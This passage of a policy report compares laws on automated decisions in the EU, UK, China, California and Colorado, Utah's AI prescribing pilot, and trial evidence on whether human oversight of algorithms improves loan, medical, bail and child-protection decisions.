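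A repeal may achieve little, however, if nobody remembers how to do the work. Suppose the agency had 400 caseworkers, and ten years after the vote it has 12. Training takes two years, and each experienced caseworker can train four people at a time. The agency would have 60 caseworkers after two years, 300 after four and all 400 after six, so carrying out the repeal would take longer than most governments last. A majority that wants to leave its successors a real choice has to keep enough caseworkers deciding claims throughout, and give the law an expiry date so that somebody has to defend it again.

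### The liberal reply

Liberals have good reason to distrust the argument from accumulation. If 5 cents of harm to each neighbour is enough to justify control, the majority can control nearly everything, because almost anything a person does affects everyone else slightly. People who shop online make the high street a little emptier, and people who stop going to church make it harder for the congregation to pay for repairs.

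Mill responded to an argument of this kind from a campaigner for banning alcohol, who said other people's drinking violated his "social rights" by weakening and demoralising society. Mill thought the principle monstrous because it gave everyone a right to perfect conduct from everyone else and would justify any violation of liberty.

In the town example, whether a ban helps depends on the size of the harm. If each delegation cost every resident half a cent instead of 5 cents, it would cost the town $5 and still bring in $10. If all 1,000 residents delegated, each would end up $5 a month better off, and a ban would make everybody poorer. The break-even point is 1 cent. Nobody can measure the effect of one agent-written letter on local democracy that precisely, so a majority can always claim that the harm is 5 cents if it dislikes AI, or zero if it likes AI.

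A ban would also ignore differences in how much people need to delegate. For most residents, writing to the council is a chore worth avoiding. For a blind man whose agent reads his post aloud and drafts his replies, delegation may be worth $200 a month and may be his only way to deal with the council without asking a relative. Even if his delegation costs each resident 5 cents, the benefit to him exceeds the total cost to the town by $150. A council can also be intolerant of people who don't delegate, as when it saves money by abolishing paper forms and tells the few people who use them to get an agent.

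One of Ball's principles for his team is that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth. He accepts that a small but serious category of risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a choice, which seems right for Joan's savings. But a strict burden of proof is dangerous when harm is both gradual and irreversible, because the proof may come too late to help. Ball told his Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

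### A range with choices inside it

Society can limit how much AI decides without requiring the same level of automation for everyone. It could set a maximum, and perhaps a minimum, for each kind of decision. Road law similarly bars drivers from doing 120 miles an hour or 10 on a motorway, but lets them choose their speed within the limits.

The other answers to Joan's form amount to extreme ranges of allowed automation. A ban on machine verdicts in criminal trials sets a low maximum, Lobel's duty to use the better machine sets a high minimum, and letting individuals decide everything would allow any level.

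In the town, a range could do better than either a ban or complete freedom. Suppose most of the benefit of delegating comes from routine chores, and most of the harm comes from letting agents argue about planning:

| What residents delegate | Gain to each | Cost to every resident of each delegation | Result for each if all delegate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chores | $7 | 0.1 cents | +$6 |
| Planning objections | $3 | 4.9 cents | −$46 |
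| Both | $10 | 5 cents | −$40 |

If the council accepts agents for streetlights and bins but wants to hear about planning from residents themselves, everyone can be $6 a month better off. A resident who enjoys phoning about the bins can still phone. The council can make an exception for the blind man, who gains far more from delegating than the town loses. It could also hold a public meeting every month, however few letters arrived, which might reduce the harm from agents enough for it to accept them for more matters.

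When institutions make decisions about people, a legal range of automation levels isn't enough to give those people a choice. Suppose the law allows anything from level 1 to level 7 for loans, so that a human at the bank always learns what the model has done. The bank could legally use level 7 for every applicant, and Joan's form would then offer her only one option. The law must also specify who chooses within the range and whether the bank has to offer more than one option.

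A range also doesn't settle who should set it. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei says that society, governments, companies and individuals should share decisions about automation. A range is one way to share them. Legislators are well placed to set the upper limit on automation in benefit decisions, because the public has to live with the system and can vote them out. They don't need to know whether Maria would rather talk to a caseworker, which would be hard for them to judge, because she can make that choice herself within the range.

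## What the law now lets people choose

Legislators have begun to set permitted ranges for automated decisions, but people have little choice within them. Most of the laws let the bank decide how much to automate and give Joan rights only after it has refused her. A few would let her avoid the model from the start, with large exceptions, but none entitles her to choose among all three boxes on her form.

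In December 2026 the main rules are roughly as follows, though companies don't have to comply with California's and Colorado's until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Decisions covered | Before the decision | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban, unless a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | An explanation, and usually human review |
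| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Those that rely on certain high-risk systems, even if a human decides | A notice, under a separate article | An explanation |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant ones without meaningful human involvement | No opt-out, but tighter limits on the use of sensitive data | Information, human review and a chance to contest |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated ones with a major effect | A right to refuse, if no human takes part | An explanation |
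| California: privacy regulations | Significant ones without a qualified human | A notice and an opt-out, which the business may replace with an appeal | An explanation, and the appeal if there was no opt-out |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Those that a machine "materially influences" | A notice | An explanation, correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

### A ban that reads like a right

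Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or a right that people had to invoke. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs a legal ground before it automates even one refusal, but if Joan has to invoke it, the bank can automate every refusal and wait to see who objects. Few people object, so the difference is large in practice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2021) thought Article 22 hadn't had the impact legislators hoped for, perhaps because claimants were reluctant to pay to establish what its terms meant.

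In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that a company can breach it even if no individual has invoked it.

But the exceptions are wide. A company may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, where a contract isn't enough.

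If the bank asks Joan to consent, she gets something close to a real choice. Consent under the GDPR has to be free, and it isn't free if she would lose the loan by saying no, so the bank would have to keep a loan officer to decide applications from people who decline. She could also say yes, so this is one of the few rules that let a person choose more automation than the default. But the bank decides which exception to rely on. If it can show that automation is necessary for the contract, it doesn't have to ask her, and she gets an officer only if she contests a refusal.

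### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a German lender rejected an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a number, and that the lender had made the decision.

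The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

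In the version of Joan's loan where an officer decides with the help of a score, the officer's signature won't take the decision outside Article 22 if officers depart from the score in 1 case out of 100, but it probably will if they depart from it in 30. The Court gave no figure for the cases in between, so a bank has to look at how its officers behave to judge whether Article 22 applies, much as Hsu and colleagues do when they read approval logs.

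The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. The Court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Under that approach, the bank could tell Joan that she scored 580, that it lends from 600, and that she would have scored 620 without last year's missed payment.

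A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right. The company can't simply withhold the information, as SCHUFA had done.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) extends the right to an explanation to decisions that a human makes. It covers decisions based on the output of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the effects are serious and the person considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Joan could therefore ask the bank to explain a refusal even if an officer had weighed the score carefully, but she still couldn't ask for someone or something else to decide.

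It isn't clear when she could use this right. The Act's rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed on new dates, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the agreement, the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them moves to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the delay doesn't appear to affect, but the rules that define a high-risk system are delayed. A bank could argue that the right doesn't cover any system until those rules apply.

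### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU technology law. The new text would have listed the circumstances in which companies may automate decisions, and dropped the wording about a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a bank with capable loan officers has some difficulty arguing that it needs to refuse Joan automatically, but under the proposal the availability of those officers would not have weakened its argument.

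EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change to "necessary" would have let nearly any lender use the contract exception, even though the three exceptions themselves stayed the same.

National governments seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, rewrote much of the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the two halves of the Omnibus had "diverged sharply", and only the AI half had a provisional deal. The original Article 22 remains in force.

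### Britain drops the ban

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to fully automate its decision on Joan's loan, but it must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A ban similar to the old one still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

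In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, when the Act was still a bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that it left individuals to enforce their rights when companies should have to show why automation was permissible. He described the change fairly, but people aren't necessarily worse off, because under the EU's contract exception Joan would also have to ask for a human after the refusal. The difference is greatest for decisions that no exception would have covered. A British company can now automate these, and no human will be involved unless the person complains.

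Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human involvement has two legal functions in Britain. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards people can ask for when a decision is solely automated. A council can therefore avoid the safeguards by involving an officer at the start. The Act requires the officer's involvement to be "meaningful", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

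In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output hasn't shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view.

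The committee recommended an AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the fundamental aim was to ensure people know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. The government had two months to respond. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

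### China's right to refuse

On paper, Chinese law gives Joan more choice than British law does. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person may demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests, and may refuse to let the company make that decision solely by automated means. The law's definition of automated decision-making includes analysing someone's finances and credit, so a loan decision should qualify.

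Article 24 contains no exception for contracts or consent, and it doesn't say what has to replace the automated decision. A bank could have an officer look at the model's refusal for a minute and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. The bank could then respect Joan's refusal of an automated decision without giving her an officer who judges the loan without the model. If the bank rejects her request, she may sue.

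The same article forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices. The ban protects people whether or not they make a choice, so it reaches many more of them, since most shoppers will never ask a website how it set a price.

### California lets the business choose

California's privacy regulations contain the clearest opt-out in the table. They cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare services when a system fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, to keep a system outside the rules, a human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

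Before using such a system, the business must give people a notice that explains what kinds of personal information affect the output, what role any human has, how to opt out, and how the business will decide about people who do. The business must also say that it is not allowed to retaliate, which should make it hard for a bank to charge Joan extra for the officer. If she opts out before the model has processed her data, the bank must not run the model on it.

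But the business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In effect, California lets Joan's bank decide whether she can opt out. The bank will probably prefer appeals, because they come only from people it has refused, and it takes a person less time to review the model's output than to decide from scratch.

An employer or college doesn't have to offer even an appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the work or the course, and if the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Lobel should approve of this exception, since people lose the right to avoid a system once it is good enough. However, the exception doesn't require the system to be better than the people who would otherwise decide.

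The rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data.

### Colorado's long road to a narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions in May 2024. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, then repealed it less than two months before that date (Byte Back, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it further, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date.

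The new law covers more decisions than California's rules do. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law still applies if an officer weighs the score carefully. The law also covers insurance and public benefits, and small companies as well as large ones.

People get less choice in return. The company must disclose that it uses such a system, but a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. There is no right to opt out (WSGR Data Advisor, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026). An older Colorado privacy law does let people opt out of some profiling, but it exempts banks.

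A company that refuses someone or offers her materially worse terms has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and say what part the system played. She can then have factual errors in her data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, Joan can correct a bank file that wrongly shows a missed payment, but if the file is right and the model drew a bad conclusion from it, she has to ask for human review.

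The law requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to it. In August the attorney general's office published draft regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). According to Seyfarth, another law firm, these would also require reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and able to do the review without the system's help. That is close to what Ploug and Holm wanted from a second opinion.

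The draft would also require more specific explanations, so a company couldn't just cite its internal standards. If a score was a principal reason for the outcome, the company would have to disclose it. In the draft's example, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because a model rated the risk of damage at 82 out of 100. The office issued a revised draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January.

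The statute provides for review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that, under the August draft, the presumption would favour review when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. Joan's van wouldn't qualify, but a family about to lose its home might.

The law would do almost nothing for many of the patients discussed so far, because it exempts most healthcare providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers or decide who gets help with bills. A hospital in Denver has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but it doesn't have to let the woman with the mole refuse them or ask for a review.

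Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and no one else can sue under it. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before facing a penalty. The legislature appropriated $46,190 to carry out the law in its first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

### Joan applies in January

Suppose Joan, who works for herself in Sacramento, applies to a large bank on 11 January 2027 for a loan to buy a van for her business. California's opt-out rules probably apply because the van is for business use. The rules exempt data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that concerns products for personal, family or household use, so if she wanted a family car instead, most of her application would be exempt. A separate exemption covers much of what lenders do with credit reports, so it's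 unclear how much she could opt out of if the bank's model uses her credit report together with her accounts.

If the rules apply and the model decides alone, the bank sends her a notice that explains the system and offers an appeal but no opt-out. The model rejects her application the same afternoon. She appeals that evening and attaches the contract to maintain 200 boilers. The bank has 45 days to respond, until 25 February, and can extend this to 90 days, until 11 April, when the heating season is ending. An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but it may come too late to help her because she needed the van in January.

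Under California's rules, Joan would have had no notice, opt-out or appeal if a qualified officer had weighed the model's score before refusing her, because the state treats the officer's review as sufficient protection.

Now suppose she lives in Denver. Colorado's law covers any individual whose eligibility a company evaluates in a consequential decision, so it shouldn't matter that the van is for work. It applies whether the model decides alone or an officer uses its score. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that the law also covers data that California's rules exempt, so she would have the same protection if she wanted a family car.

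The Denver bank posts a notice beside the application form and refuses Joan on 11 January. It has to explain the decision and her rights by 10 February. It can use the notice of reasons that federal credit law already requires, if that notice includes what Colorado law requires. Joan finds that the model treated her winter earnings as a sign of unstable income. Her file contains no factual errors to correct, so she asks for a review. If the bank considers a review commercially unreasonable, she can complain to the attorney general.

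Joan would do best at a California bank that offers the opt-out, because she could have an officer decide from the start. She would do worst at a California bank where an officer glances at the score but satisfies the three-part test on paper. Neither California nor Colorado would let her insist on the model if the bank used only officers, or on a better model than the bank's own. In Colorado she could at least find out the system's name, version and developer.

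### How often people use these rights

There appear to be no published figures on how often people use any of these rights. From 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report every year on enforcement actions and the chances companies got to fix violations, but the reports don't have to include how many people asked for a review or how many refusals reviewers overturned.

The missing figures affect what counts as commercially reasonable. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, asked Colorado to let businesses deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, when reassessing them would be commercially unreasonable. Businesses would have to disclose the criteria behind the refusal. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 card applications a year and each review takes 20 minutes. If 2% of those applicants ask for a review, the work takes about 670 hours, less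 than half of one employee's year. If 50% ask, the bank needs about nine employees. A high volume of refusals therefore makes review expensive only if many people request it, and a bank that expects many requests should perhaps find out why people want a review.

Businesses have a better argument about timing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that final rules will appear only shortly before companies have to follow them. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". This may reassure banks, but in 2027 an ordinary applicant whose bank wrongly denies her a review will probably have nobody to enforce her right to one.

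### Acne cream in Utah

Lenders can generally automate decisions unless a law stops them, but an AI system can't prescribe drugs until a state permits it, because states reserve that power for licensed professionals. Utah first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Since 5 October 2026, the state has also let an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

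The state limited both what the system may decide and how much it may do unsupervised. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight then loosens as it treats more people:

| Patients | What the physician does | Approximate level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | 5 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 7 |
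| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | 8 |

A patient can use the system or see a doctor, but she can't choose which stage of oversight applies to her. Patient 100 gets a physician's approval in advance and patient 101 doesn't, even if patient 101 is more nervous. Patient 101 could reasonably ask why the company can't offer her advance approval for an extra fee. If it did, the state would set the minimum level of oversight and patients could buy more.

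Utah started with acne because errors there do less harm, so physicians need to check fewer prescriptions before the state lets patients choose. If physicians approve 100 prescriptions and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 patients without a mistake about one time in 20. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. Most people would accept a 0.6% chance of an unsuitable skin cream to avoid a doctor's visit. The same chance of a serious error with a blood thinner would be alarming, and physicians would need to check many thousands of prescriptions to show that the rate was much lower.

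## Whether a human option makes decisions better

Utah has physicians check the acne system's prescriptions because it expects doctors to catch the bad ones. Most laws on automated decisions are based on the same assumption about loan officers and caseworkers. Researchers have tested this assumption in many settings and found that it holds in some.

People often confuse three arrangements. An officer can decide on Joan's loan without a model, decide after reading a model's recommendation, or review a refusal that the model has already issued. We can learn little about one arrangement from evidence about another. For example, if doctors with AI do better than doctors without it, that is a reason to give doctors AI, but the AI might do better still without the doctors.

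### Oversight and advice

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most of the evidence is against all three approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release.

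Green also thinks these policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm, defend it by pointing to the official who signs off on it, and leave that official with the blame. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works and get public approval before using the algorithm.

More studies have looked at people taking advice from AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in Joan's second box. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

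The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an equally accurate AI each time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
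| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good way to judge whether an AI's recommendation about a review is right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the models in it are older than those Joan's bank could license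 today. If newer models beat people at more tasks, giving a human the final say will make the result worse on more tasks.

If accuracy were all that mattered, Joan should usually prefer the second box to the third, and the first to the second when the model is better than the officers. But this conclusion rests on averages over very different experiments, many of which had no real consequences. A few trials have measured what happened to real people.

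### Hospitals

The best of them concerns breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI used risk scores to sort mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do with AI.

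Screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which is good evidence that AI made screening no worse. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm. Still, a woman who insisted on radiologists without AI would probably have got a slightly less sensitive test.

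Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI alone, which MASAI did not. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98 cancers for every 100 that two radiologists found, and AI with one radiologist found 104. Both results were close enough to 100 to count as no worse than two radiologists. So the radiologist working with AI probably helped a little.

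AI advice has also saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software read heart traces and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The physicians then decided what to do. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

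Physicians have had more trouble using AI for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That model is now very old, and AI helped physicians more in a newer experiment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

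Sánchez has a plausible explanation for why screening benefits more reliably. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it's right, a model that flagged an odd transaction in Joan's accounts would help an officer more than one that rated her a bad risk.

### Courts, child protection and loans

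*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk score's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation didn't measurably change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the score automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have been required to post bail.

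This score is a simple formula based on age and criminal history, so the trial provides little evidence about better models. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), contrasts the trial with a well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. They estimated that following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their standards more consistently.

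The best evidence for keeping a human in charge comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

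The model used past records but not the new allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud. The teams' notes suggest that the score helped them see the allegation in light of the family's history. They didn't simply investigate the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though the law prevented a direct test.

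Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in lending, with repayment results for similar applicants whose loans were decided by officers, by models or by both. The closest evidence is an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the participants followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. If the bank's model is unfair to women who run their own businesses, Joan's second box may give her little protection.

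### Why reviewers defer, or override wrongly

Suppose the bank's model errs in 8% of cases and an officer working alone errs in 12%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18% of applications, and the model will be right in 61% of those disagreements. If the officer always follows her own view, the error rate will be 12%, and if she always defers to the model, it will stay at 8%. She improves on the model only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. If she could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, the error rate would fall to about 1%, the share of cases where both are wrong.

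So a good reviewer could be very valuable, but she needs to know when to doubt herself and when to doubt the machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On these 12, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% for the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% for the least experienced. The results show that a few good suggestions can be enough to make people stop checking, but not how much harm deference does in practice, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one.

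An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. When ten British screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had not marked, they caught a median of 39%, compared with 71% when they read without AI. The problem isn't limited to advice from machines. In another experiment, doctors did about equally badly when the same wrong advice came from a human expert. Following a usually reliable adviser is sensible most of the time, but it fails when the adviser is wrong, and the bank employs a reviewer to catch those cases.

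Judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that they rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. Judges often override the algorithm, and some do it well. In a study of 62 judges, those who beat the algorithm paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict risk particularly well.

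### Training, time and authority

Lawmakers usually respond to these problems by requiring trained reviewers with enough time and the power to overrule the machine. Training seems to help less than hoped. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model worsened the reasoning of 44 physicians even though all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented some of the harm. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people didn't learn to ignore poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

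Feedback may matter more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. A loan officer gets feedback only years later, when she learns whether the people she approved repaid, and gets none about the people she refused.

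Giving people enough time to review decisions is expensive. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that if a company had enough staff to review every decision properly, the staff could have made the decisions themselves. This is true when people review everything, but MASAI saved nearly half the work by giving most scans to one reader and only the risky ones to a second. A bank could likewise give its officers an hour for each difficult file and none for the easy ones. Neither the bail trial nor the child-protection trial varied how long people had to decide, so it is unclear how much an extra hour would improve their decisions.

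An officer can't correct a refusal without the authority to change it. But the Wisconsin judge had complete authority to ignore the score, did so in a quarter of cases, and decided no better than without the score. The Colorado social workers had the same freedom and did much better. The most obvious difference is that they had important information the algorithm lacked, and they also had colleagues to argue with. Joan's officer has little basis for disagreeing with the model if she sees only its inputs and score, but she might have a very good one if she also reads the contract to maintain 200 boilers.

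An officer who decides without AI avoids its bad advice, but she may be getting worse at the job. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they adopted it and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but if AI use caused it, a human option can deteriorate quickly once AI does most of the work.

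### Review after a refusal

The law most often offers human review on request after an automated decision, and researchers know less about this arrangement than any other. Green expects little from it, because people have to ask for the review after the harm is done, and the reviewer has the usual difficulty judging the machine's output. Most of this is inferred from studies of people who saw a machine's recommendation before they decided.

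For Joan, reviewing refusals has one advantage over advising. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who gets a warning whenever the model is unsure about an applicant. The most troubling case is when the model would have approved the loan but the lender refuses it, perhaps because of prejudice. This can happen in Joan's second box, but not if officers review only refusals, since they never see the applicants the model approved.

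For Joan, a review takes time but can't turn a yes into a no. The errors it adds are loans to people who won't repay. Huq's point that appeals can add more errors than they remove still holds, but the bank pays for the added errors, while applicants bear the wrongful denials.

### Who opts out

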